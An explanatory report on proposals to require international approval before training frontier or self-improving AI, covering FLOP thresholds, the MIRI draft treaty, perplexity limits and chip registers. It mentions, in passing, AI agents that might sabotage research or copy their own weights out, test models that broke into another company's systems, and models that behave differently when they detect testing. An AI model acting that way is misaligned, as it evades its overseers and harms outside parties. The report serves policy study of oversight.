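# International approval before training AGI or self-improving AI: compute registers, treaty declarations and the power to sign off

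## What approval before training means, and where the idea came from

Approval before training is a proposed rule that nobody may start a large training run, the computation that produces an AI model, until a public authority has agreed to it. In the international version, states would adopt the rule by treaty, register the chips that such runs need, declare each planned run to a common body, and let inspectors check what the chips are doing. Such treaties exist only as drafts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the most detailed one in November 2025.

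### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is a neural network. Layers of simple processing nodes pass information along connections, and each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter. To train the network, engineers gather an enormous collection of text, images and other data, and run a program that feeds it through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. This takes thousands of specialised chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the data, staff and computing power for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

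The first training run, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Then, in post-training, developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Both methods change the model's weights, so both count as training. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. Since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during inference, so a permit that covered only pre-training would miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

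Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on numbers in a computer's decimal-like format. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip often used as a yardstick, can perform about 990 trillion of them per second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s working for a week reach roughly 10²² FLOP, a one followed by 22 zeros. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives two reasons why would-be regulators like this measure. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and computation depends on physical chips that come from a concentrated supply chain and that governments can find and count. The link between computation and capability is an observed pattern that may not always hold.

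### AGI, superintelligence and self-improving AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains, and superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Both definitions come from the MIRI draft, presented with a long commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty articles use a starker definition of superintelligence: any AI with abilities so far beyond human ones that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so under the draft anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence.

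*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier treaty text, defines AGI as AI with human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". A lawyer could argue that existing models already meet that definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by February 2026 leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in many subjects, though they still failed at some basic tasks.

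Self-improving AI does a substantial part of the research and engineering behind more capable AI. The worry is a feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement, in which each generation speeds up work on the next. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Their main concern is superintelligence, but because of this risk they want development to stop before it reaches any AGI that could automate AI research.

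### Notification, licence, cap and ban

People who call for "approval" may mean quite different rules. The mildest is a duty to notify, under which the developer tells an authority about a training run but the authority cannot block it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers of very large models to report in this way.

A licence requirement reverses the default, so that a training run is forbidden until someone approves it and the developer has to make the case for approval. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, called for licensing before development and again before release.

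A cap forbids every training run above a set number of FLOP, whatever case the developer makes and however careful the people in charge are. A ban forbids a kind of system, whatever its size. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that one British bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems".

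An inspector can check a compute cap before training, at least roughly, by looking at the chips and the schedule. A ban targets what people actually fear, but the inspector has nothing to measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base limits on what a trained system can do, but they use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

Treaty drafts usually combine these rules. Miotti proposed a compute cap, a regulated band below it, and a ban on AGI and superintelligence. The MIRI draft similarly allows small training runs, requires a report and a permit for medium ones, and bans large ones. It also bans building superintelligence by any means. Apart from special exemptions, such as those for medical technology or safety evaluations, permits exist only for models well below the frontier, so an AGI developer could not apply for one.

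Scholefield and colleagues recommend a more permissive treaty. Developers could go ahead with large training runs under rigorous audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes, most of them government bodies that test models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The two groups disagree about whether anyone is competent to give approval. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to make a very advanced AI reliably share human values, so a licence for such a system would certify something its issuer cannot know.

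### Two meanings of attestation

People in this field use the word "attestation" in two senses. In law and auditing, it means a signed statement, such as a declaration by a company officer or a government that a planned run will stay within the agreed size and use only registered chips. How much such a statement can be trusted depends on the consequences of lying in it.

In computer security, hardware attestation is a report that a chip produces on its identity, its state or the software it is running, signed with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from that chip and has not been altered. Attestation can back up the officer's signature by confirming that the declared software is the software in use. It cannot show that the resulting model will be safe, and it does little about chips that nobody has located. Scher and colleagues judged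 remote attestation to be at an early stage in 2025, and noted that owners of hidden chips could decline to install the necessary firmware. Their draft starts with on-site inspectors instead.

### One training run, from register to penalty

Suppose a company in a member state wants to train a model at 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 100 H100s about six days at full rated speed. Under the terms that Scher and colleagues drafted, its government must first have registered the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and must update the entry at least every 90 days. Before the run begins, the government must report it to the treaty's technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Both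 must agree in writing, so either can stop the run. During training, the technical body can demand copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. If the company trains the model without following these steps, the presumption about superintelligence applies. The treaty's governing council could then demand extra monitoring, make the company's state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other states could attack the facility by cyber or military means.

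### Why act before training and not before release

Regulators commonly check a product just before it reaches the public. Car makers run crash tests, and toy makers test for choking hazards. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a post by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that this approach suits products whose main risk is to the customer. A powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal its weights, and employees can secretly use it for their own purposes. An AI agent pursuing goals its developers did not intend could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, and some of this could happen during training. A test before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late to prevent the other harms.

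METR also pointed out that some steps are easier to undo than others. A company can take a model off its public service, so that outsiders can no longer misuse it there, and it can stop its own staff from using the model. But once the weights exist, someone may steal them, even if nobody trains the model further.

When METR wrote this in January 2025, it was mostly reasoning about what could happen. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in an internal test, including a prototype it never meant to release, had broken into another company's systems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some of the highest-risk behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of building and testing models internally grow with the models' capability,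 and described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.

This is good evidence that checks should begin before release, but weaker evidence for requiring a permit to train, because the harm arose in testing and better containment might have prevented it. METR recommended earlier tests, better forecasts of what models will be able to do, tighter security and more disclosure, but not permits.

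Scher and colleagues give a reason to go beyond early checks and require a permit for training, or prohibit it. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires much more invasive measures. A model that can do AI research is a particular problem because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. Nobody knows at what size these dangers begin, so Scher and colleagues would set the limit low and accept that it will stop some harmless training runs.

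An authority that decides before training, however, has no model to examine, so it must judge the planned size of the run, the methods, the data and the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers generally, who may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. A permit system settles the dilemma by assigning the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions on this. The researcher Righetti wants tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and a co-author, Akash Wasil, want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Uncertainty is a reason to refuse the run if the burden lies with the developer, but it lets the run proceed if the burden lies with the government.

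Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of refusing approval: lost benefits from better AI, losses to industry and financial markets, possible leaks of secrets through inspections, the end of the American lead, and surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the race to superintelligence more dangerous. Readers who think the race is much less dangerous than they do will find the drawbacks hard to justify.

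### From the first drafts to the calls for prohibition

The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted many policy proposals, including the first designs for international limits on training, which appeared in 2023. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed most of these designs. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries' oversight of civilian AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, a single international institution that would develop advanced AI while a moratorium applied to everyone else. A draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, associated with Tolga Bilge, combined a joint laboratory with an upper limit that would also apply to the laboratory.

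In November 2023 Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, published a complete treaty text in the style of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It set a cap, provided for yearly review conferences in Geneva and required states to report where they kept large concentrations of advanced chips. It created no inspectorate, and states would only have promised to negotiate in good faith about an agency to verify compliance.

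By March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues had several proposals to compare. Most set a threshold for training computation well below those in American and European rules. Above that threshold, some provided for evaluations and audits, while others reserved the larger training runs for one international laboratory.

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the draft of November 2025, which filled in much of what Miotti had left to later talks: the register, the inspectors, the deadlines and the penalties. They started from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI nearer 10%, and Scher and colleagues hold that even this would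 justify a halt. They want to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. They admitted that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and offered the text as an end goal for research and policy, with a staged path towards it.

MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version from May 2026, answers the objection about political will by noting that many policies lacked it until they suddenly gained it, and that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support might change minds. That is true of some policies, but it gives no reason to expect it of this one. The list of smaller steps that the two leading AI powers could take first is more useful, and includes a promise to notify each other of major training runs.

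Calls for outright prohibition reached legislatures in 2026. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain, and more than 70 British lawmakers asked their prime minister to support the British bill and seek an international agreement. The government declined to back the bill, according to Stan. Later that month, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged states not to wait for another warning shot. In the same week, as Aguirre noted, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. While it lasts, that refusal nearly rules out a treaty modelled on MIRI's, because the governing council would start with only two members, the United States and China.

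## Which AI systems would need approval

A permit rule must specify which planned training runs require the developer to seek approval first. Most treaty drafts base this on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. They set different thresholds, partly because they prescribe different measures for runs above them, and partly because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model.

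### The bands in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets two main thresholds for training compute. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the treaty's technical body. Developers would need approval to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from special exemptions.

The proposed lower threshold is high enough that a hobbyist would not cross it by accident. The 16 H100 chips that could reach it in a week cost around $500,000 in 2025, and models of that size had so far appeared harmless. The middle band would also let the technical body's staff see the methods in use and test the resulting models, so they could notice if AI kept improving despite the treaty.

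The upper limit is a little below the compute used to train strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The draft does not outlaw them, since anyone can download the weights of many. A developer could still make one of them more dangerous with further training, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Any training on a model older than the treaty counts as post-training, which stops a company from resuming an old pre-training run under the looser limit. The commentary describes the 10²³ limit as a rule for these older models, but the article's wording would also cover post-training of new ones.

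Arms-control treaties have used numerical limits before. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The limits in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships, so there is precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. Scher and colleagues value numerical limits because they leave less room for disputes over interpretation.

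The definition of a FLOP also matters, because chips can work with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and work faster when the numbers are shorter. Under the MIRI draft, a developer counts either the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the count. Miotti's proposed treaty from 2023 defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most training at 16 bits or fewer, and a lawyer could argue that such runs barely count under that definition.

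### Rival thresholds and the models of 2026

Miotti's treaty also bans training models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but its regulated band starts at 10²¹ FLOP, about the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Developers of models in that band would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, security rules and predictions of dangerous abilities. The ban also covers possessing and using models above 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would have outlawed existing models that the MIRI draft does not ban.

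In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti now leads, proposes a higher threshold for national regulators. Developers would need a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Data centres would need a separate licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is about 100 H100s. Companies that build on a licensed model would also need a licence, but approval would be automatic if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

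The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties, but doesn't need the Commission's permission to train the model.

Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes*, the annex to an essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes the most permissive ban. It would require American companies to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and would prohibit runs above 10²⁷.

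For comparison, the largest training run known in mid-2026 to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of such runs, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Line (FLOP) | What happens above it | Size of the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti: regulated development | 500,000 times the line |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: approval needed | 50,000 times |
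| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues: no post-training of older models | applies to post-training only |
| 10²⁴ | Miotti, Scher and colleagues: forbidden | 500 times |
| 10²⁵ | EU: notification and safety duties; ControlAI: licence; Keep The Future Human: registration | 50 times |
| 10²⁷ | Keep The Future Human: forbidden | half the line |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and some 2026 models are probably larger. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run of mid-2026 would have used around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Outside estimates for some 2026 models are lower, slightly above 10²⁷ FLOP. By either figure, developers have probably reached even Aguirre's cap, which left room for growth when it appeared in 2025.

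Nobody outside the companies can be sure which training runs exceed a FLOP threshold, because many developers publish too little to calculate the size of a run. Epoch AI has had to infer the computation used for some language models from their benchmark scores. A regulator who did the same would defeat the purpose of counting FLOP, which is to avoid having to judge ability. A FLOP threshold therefore needs either honest reports from developers or inspectors.

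The compute threshold also determines how many developers have to apply. Epoch AI counts only notable models in its projections, and warns that the number of published models above a low threshold such as 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times higher than it projects. A permit threshold of 10²² FLOP would cover many university groups and small companies that do not aim to build AGI.

### How a fixed threshold loosens

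Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation by improving the network's design, the data and the training method. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year.

Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. It will take about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP next year, 1.1 × 10²³ the year after and 3.7 × 10²² in three years. In general, if the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, it drops from *A* to *B* in ln(*A*/*B*) / ln(*r*) years. With *r* = 3, it falls from 10²⁴ to 10²² in ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years, after which anyone could train the dangerous model without approval.

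The MIRI draft has already lost much of its margin in this way. It compared its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with models of August 2025. With threefold progress a year, each FLOP would have become about 4.3 times as effective in the sixteen months to December 2026. A training run at the limit would now achieve roughly what 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP did then, which is the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, one of the models the limit was meant to stay below. Scher and colleagues expected this kind of loss before any treaty took effect, and chose a low limit partly for that reason.

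The threefold estimate may also be out of date, because Ho and colleagues worked with language models from before the recent growth of reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text, a measure explained below. METR calculated from these figures that the measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This makes a faster decline than threefold plausible, but it does not translate directly into a new value for *r*, because larger runs and better methods both contribute. Only the first row of the table below rests on a published estimate, and the others show how sensitive the result is.

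| Yearly fall in computation needed | A 10²⁴ run after three years | Time until it passes below 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 10²¹ | 2 years |

Progress is also uneven. The transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would. Another such discovery would weaken the thresholds with little warning.

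Lowering the thresholds could offset gains in training efficiency, but not for long. The yearly review conferences in Miotti's treaty could lower them, though if efficiency triples each year, a threshold would allow models worth three times as much computation by the next meeting. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body respond to an urgent case by changing a threshold immediately for thirty days. But after four years of threefold cuts, the 10²² FLOP threshold would be about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a day and a half. Soon afterwards the rule would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

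This is why their draft restricts research on algorithms as well as large training runs. Without the research restriction, the compute thresholds would become ineffective within a few years, so rejecting a research ban also means giving up a lasting compute limit.

### What FLOP leave out

Two training runs that use the same amount of compute can produce very different systems. According to Epoch AI, the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, which could only play the board game Go. GPT-3 passed the same mark in 2020 and could write essays, translate and answer questions. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover all three, although an authority could exempt the Go models.

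Size became a worse guide to ability when developers turned to reinforcement learning. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pre-trained model that many people found disappointing. GPT-5 followed that summer. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that continuing this trend with GPT-5 would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. OpenAI did not attempt this and used other methods to improve the model.

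Epoch AI looked at whether AI progress sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration, but the fourth, built from a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Developers made both changes within a few months of each other, so the data cannot separate their effects.

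The MIRI draft counts the FLOP used for reinforcement learning but not for inference. A company could keep a model below every threshold and then get more capability from it by running it for longer, running many copies, or giving it better tools.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this, but reply that nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, whereas an inspector can estimate the size of a planned run. The inspector multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the run. A thousand H100s at 40% of their rated speed would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspector can also see whether the run lasts longer than the developer declared.

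*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes AI that states must prohibit from AI that they must manage. A prohibition needs definitions "as crisp as possible", and Aguirre regards computation as a suitable basis for them because accountants can quantify and audit it. Managing permitted systems involves judgement and grey areas, so it needs capable institutions more than precise definitions.

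A low compute cap can work even if it is a poor measure of danger, provided that its supporters accept losing some harmless models, as Scher and colleagues do. A licensing system such as ControlAI's needs a more accurate measure because it is supposed to separate risky training runs from the rest. A developer with an efficient method could keep a risky run below 10²⁵ FLOP and avoid review by the regulator's licensing staff.

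### Triggers based on ability

Scher and colleagues would prefer a trigger based on what a system can do. To apply one, an authority would have to test the planned model's predecessor, or test unfinished versions during training and halt the run if one proved too capable. Testing the predecessor works if abilities grow smoothly from one model to the next. Testing during training loses some of the advantage of deciding beforehand.

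Tests of AI ability are becoming less useful for setting a threshold as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of the skills that matter for AI research. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Once that happens, human performance can no longer be used to measure further gains. A treaty with an ability threshold would need new, harder tests every few months, and its members would have to agree on each.

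Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) expects this awareness to increase, and expects new abilities that developers "may not be testing for" today. Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but a model that passes them may still have abilities that nobody looked for.

Aguirre's own scheme uses both ability and computation as criteria. It measures ability by whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong autonomy means it can carry out many-step tasks with little human oversight. Strong generality means it has a wide range of uses, including tasks it was not trained for. Strong intelligence means it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must do so across a broad range of tasks.

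A system with at most one of these properties has no requirements to meet before training. If it has two, the developer must register with a national authority. If it has all three, it counts as AGI, and the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training begins. Keep The Future Human proposes banning any system that exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second of inference until states agree to lift the cap. The inference limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s running at full speed.

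Aguirre classes GPT-4 as having generality but not intelligence or autonomy, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as having only intelligence. OpenAI's o3 counts as strong in intelligence. The leading models of late 2026 are general, match experts in many fields and work for hours on their own, so they would probably qualify for the AGI tier.

The scheme describes the concern better than a FLOP count does, and it would not restrict AlphaFold. Its weakness is that developers must predict a system's properties before training it, and they have an incentive to underestimate those properties if doing so brings lighter regulation. For the most dangerous tier, Aguirre returns to numerical thresholds, which do not depend on a forecast.

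### Rules for companies

A law could apply the approval requirement to developers instead of individual models. Any company whose AI research spending or computing power use exceeded a set threshold would need approval for its whole programme, including small experiments, reinforcement learning and heavy inference. California's 2025 law on frontier AI takes a step in this direction by applying its strictest duties to developers that have both trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

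Regulators could take some of the figures from company accounts. Epoch AI used reported spending to estimate the research computing of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Such figures are rough, because Epoch AI had to match spending in one period with models released months later.

A list of companies might not cover enough computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta probably still brings the total to less than half. Most of the remainder presumably runs harmless services, but a newcomer could rent that hardware or a government could seize it. A company can also move its research into a subsidiary, and a secret military project publishes no accounts. Company rules therefore suit a national regulator that knows its industry, but a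 treaty between rivals must also cover projects that are on nobody's list, and for those it needs a rule that applies to the chips.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a different measure. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. A week later OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Neither proposal involves a treaty, but an approving authority could use the same measure.

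Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln(*p*), which is near zero for a confident correct prediction and grows as *p* falls. The average loss over the whole text is called the log-perplexity or pre-training loss, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

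*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Assuming natural logarithms, these figures span perplexities from 2.7 to 2.0, so small differences in perplexity correspond to large differences in ability.

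An advantage of a limit on loss is that, unlike a compute threshold, it does not loosen when researchers find more efficient methods, at least where the progress is in pre-training. A more efficient method lowers the loss faster for the same computation, so the model reaches the limit sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member as preferring the measure to computation alone for this reason. An inspector could also watch the loss during a run and stop the run at the agreed value.

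Comparing companies by loss per token is awkward, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If one model splits a sentence into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 40 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, both have a total loss of 20 and predict the sentence equally well. Yet the second appears far closer to any limit set per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this. The developers would also need a common test text, since OpenAI measured its models on its own code.

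In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The most important is that it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on a general index of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

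Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily cheat by adjusting their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pre-training alone would push companies to work more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

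The figures for OpenAI's models are strong evidence against using loss as the only trigger. The objection about cheating depends more on who measures the loss, since inspectors who can read the training code are more likely to notice a deliberate handicap than rivals who see only a published number. Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring any of these raises the same difficulty that testers face with finished models. An authority could use FLOP to decide who must apply, loss to decide when a run must stop, and tests to decide whether training may resume.

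### Defining self-improvement in law

Kaplan's last measure concerns the danger that most worries many supporters of a treaty, and it is especially hard to define in a legal text. ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities, which applies even below the licensing thresholds, includes the rule that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". Read literally, this forbids a chatbot from correcting an error in training code. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies already credited AI with writing a substantial fraction of their code. Every major developer would break such a law as soon as it took effect, and the regulator would have to choose which of them to pursue.

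The MIRI draft restricts research according to its result, whether a person or a machine does the work, and does not use the term in its articles. The restricted category includes better training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs. This avoids arguments about how much of a discovery was the AI's work. But the draft sets no numerical threshold for either phrase, and researchers often can't tell how much a method helps until they try it. A division of the treaty's technical body would have to rule on doubtful cases.

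A definition based on resources may be easier to apply. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, so they need to define which uses count. They require a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still works when companies relabel projects to escape it. The simplest version counts everything an AI company does. Theirs excludes some safety work and some product development, and counts unclear cases as capabilities work. Under such a rule, a thousand AI agents designing a better model would count toward the company's limit, just as human researchers' experiments would.

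Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computation as negligible. This is sensible for routine work, which a limit on computing power cannot do much about anyway. It is less safe for research into new ideas, because a few small experiments might produce a discovery as valuable as the transformer, and the gain would appear only when somebody used it in a large training run.

An AI system can also be improved through many training runs that are each too small to need approval. In December 2025 the largest data centre could perform more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the same data centre could perform about 40,000 runs of 10²² FLOP a month. An AI system could use the results of each run to design the next. The MIRI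 draft partly closes this gap by treating a large automated search over training settings as a single run if it updates a model's parameters, but it does not define when a series of separate experiments becomes a search.

Aguirre's method of counting deals with this more thoroughly. It includes every computation that could have affected a model's output, including the work of any other AI that supplied training data or ideas, and stops only where a human has made a significant change. If a large model generates training data for a small one (distillation), the small model's total includes the training of the large one. The small model's total would be much lower under the MIRI definition, which counts only computation that optimises the model's parameters. Aguirre also leaves out failed trials that a human has discarded. By implication, trials that an AI sorts through on its own do count,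 so a fully automated research programme would count as one very large training run. Few developers keep records that would let an auditor trace all this computation, and companies would be tempted to have an employee sign off each round so that they could claim a "significant change".

An AI system might improve without changing its weights, by writing itself better instructions, building new tools or organising its copies into more effective teams. Rules about training would not cover this. The MIRI draft explicitly excludes prompting from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, though its commentary would restrict research into better inference algorithms. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would cover only very large operations. For smaller ones, the authority would need to know what the chips were running, and therefore where they were.

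## The register of AI chips and data centres

A compute register is an official record of who holds which AI chips, how many and where. The rest of a permit system depends on it, because inspectors can visit only the data centres they know about. Arms-control treaties often begin with a similar exchange of lists. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the signatories gave each other inventories of their capital ships. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union shared the coordinates of their declared arms. Scher and colleagues devote two articles and a long appendix to the register.

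### What a state would register

Article V of the draft requires each state to list every "covered chip cluster" in its jurisdiction, meaning any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if their host machines can exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on the same task. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, are a covered cluster, but two are not, because they hold exactly 16 chips.

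The state records each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist. It also records the interconnects, which carry data between chips. Training needs much faster interconnects than inference does, so inspectors can use this information to judge roughly what the owner could do with the cluster.

Each state must submit its first register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move AI chips, even within one country, needs approval from the treaty's technical body, and the government must give that body at least 14 days' notice. Inspectors may watch the move. If the chips cross a border, both governments agree the route and the handover with the technical body. In an emergency, a state can move chips first and report the move as soon as it can.

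A broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed, and the owner may not sell the parts without permission. Otherwise a company could write off a thousand good chips as faulty and install them elsewhere.

Within the same 120 days, states must bring all covered clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can reach. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get to any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Large data centres can stay where they are, in private hands, once they have the necessary monitoring. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. A hospital or bank that keeps its computers on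 site to protect confidential data might disagree. In the United States, the government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, but it would have to pay compensation.

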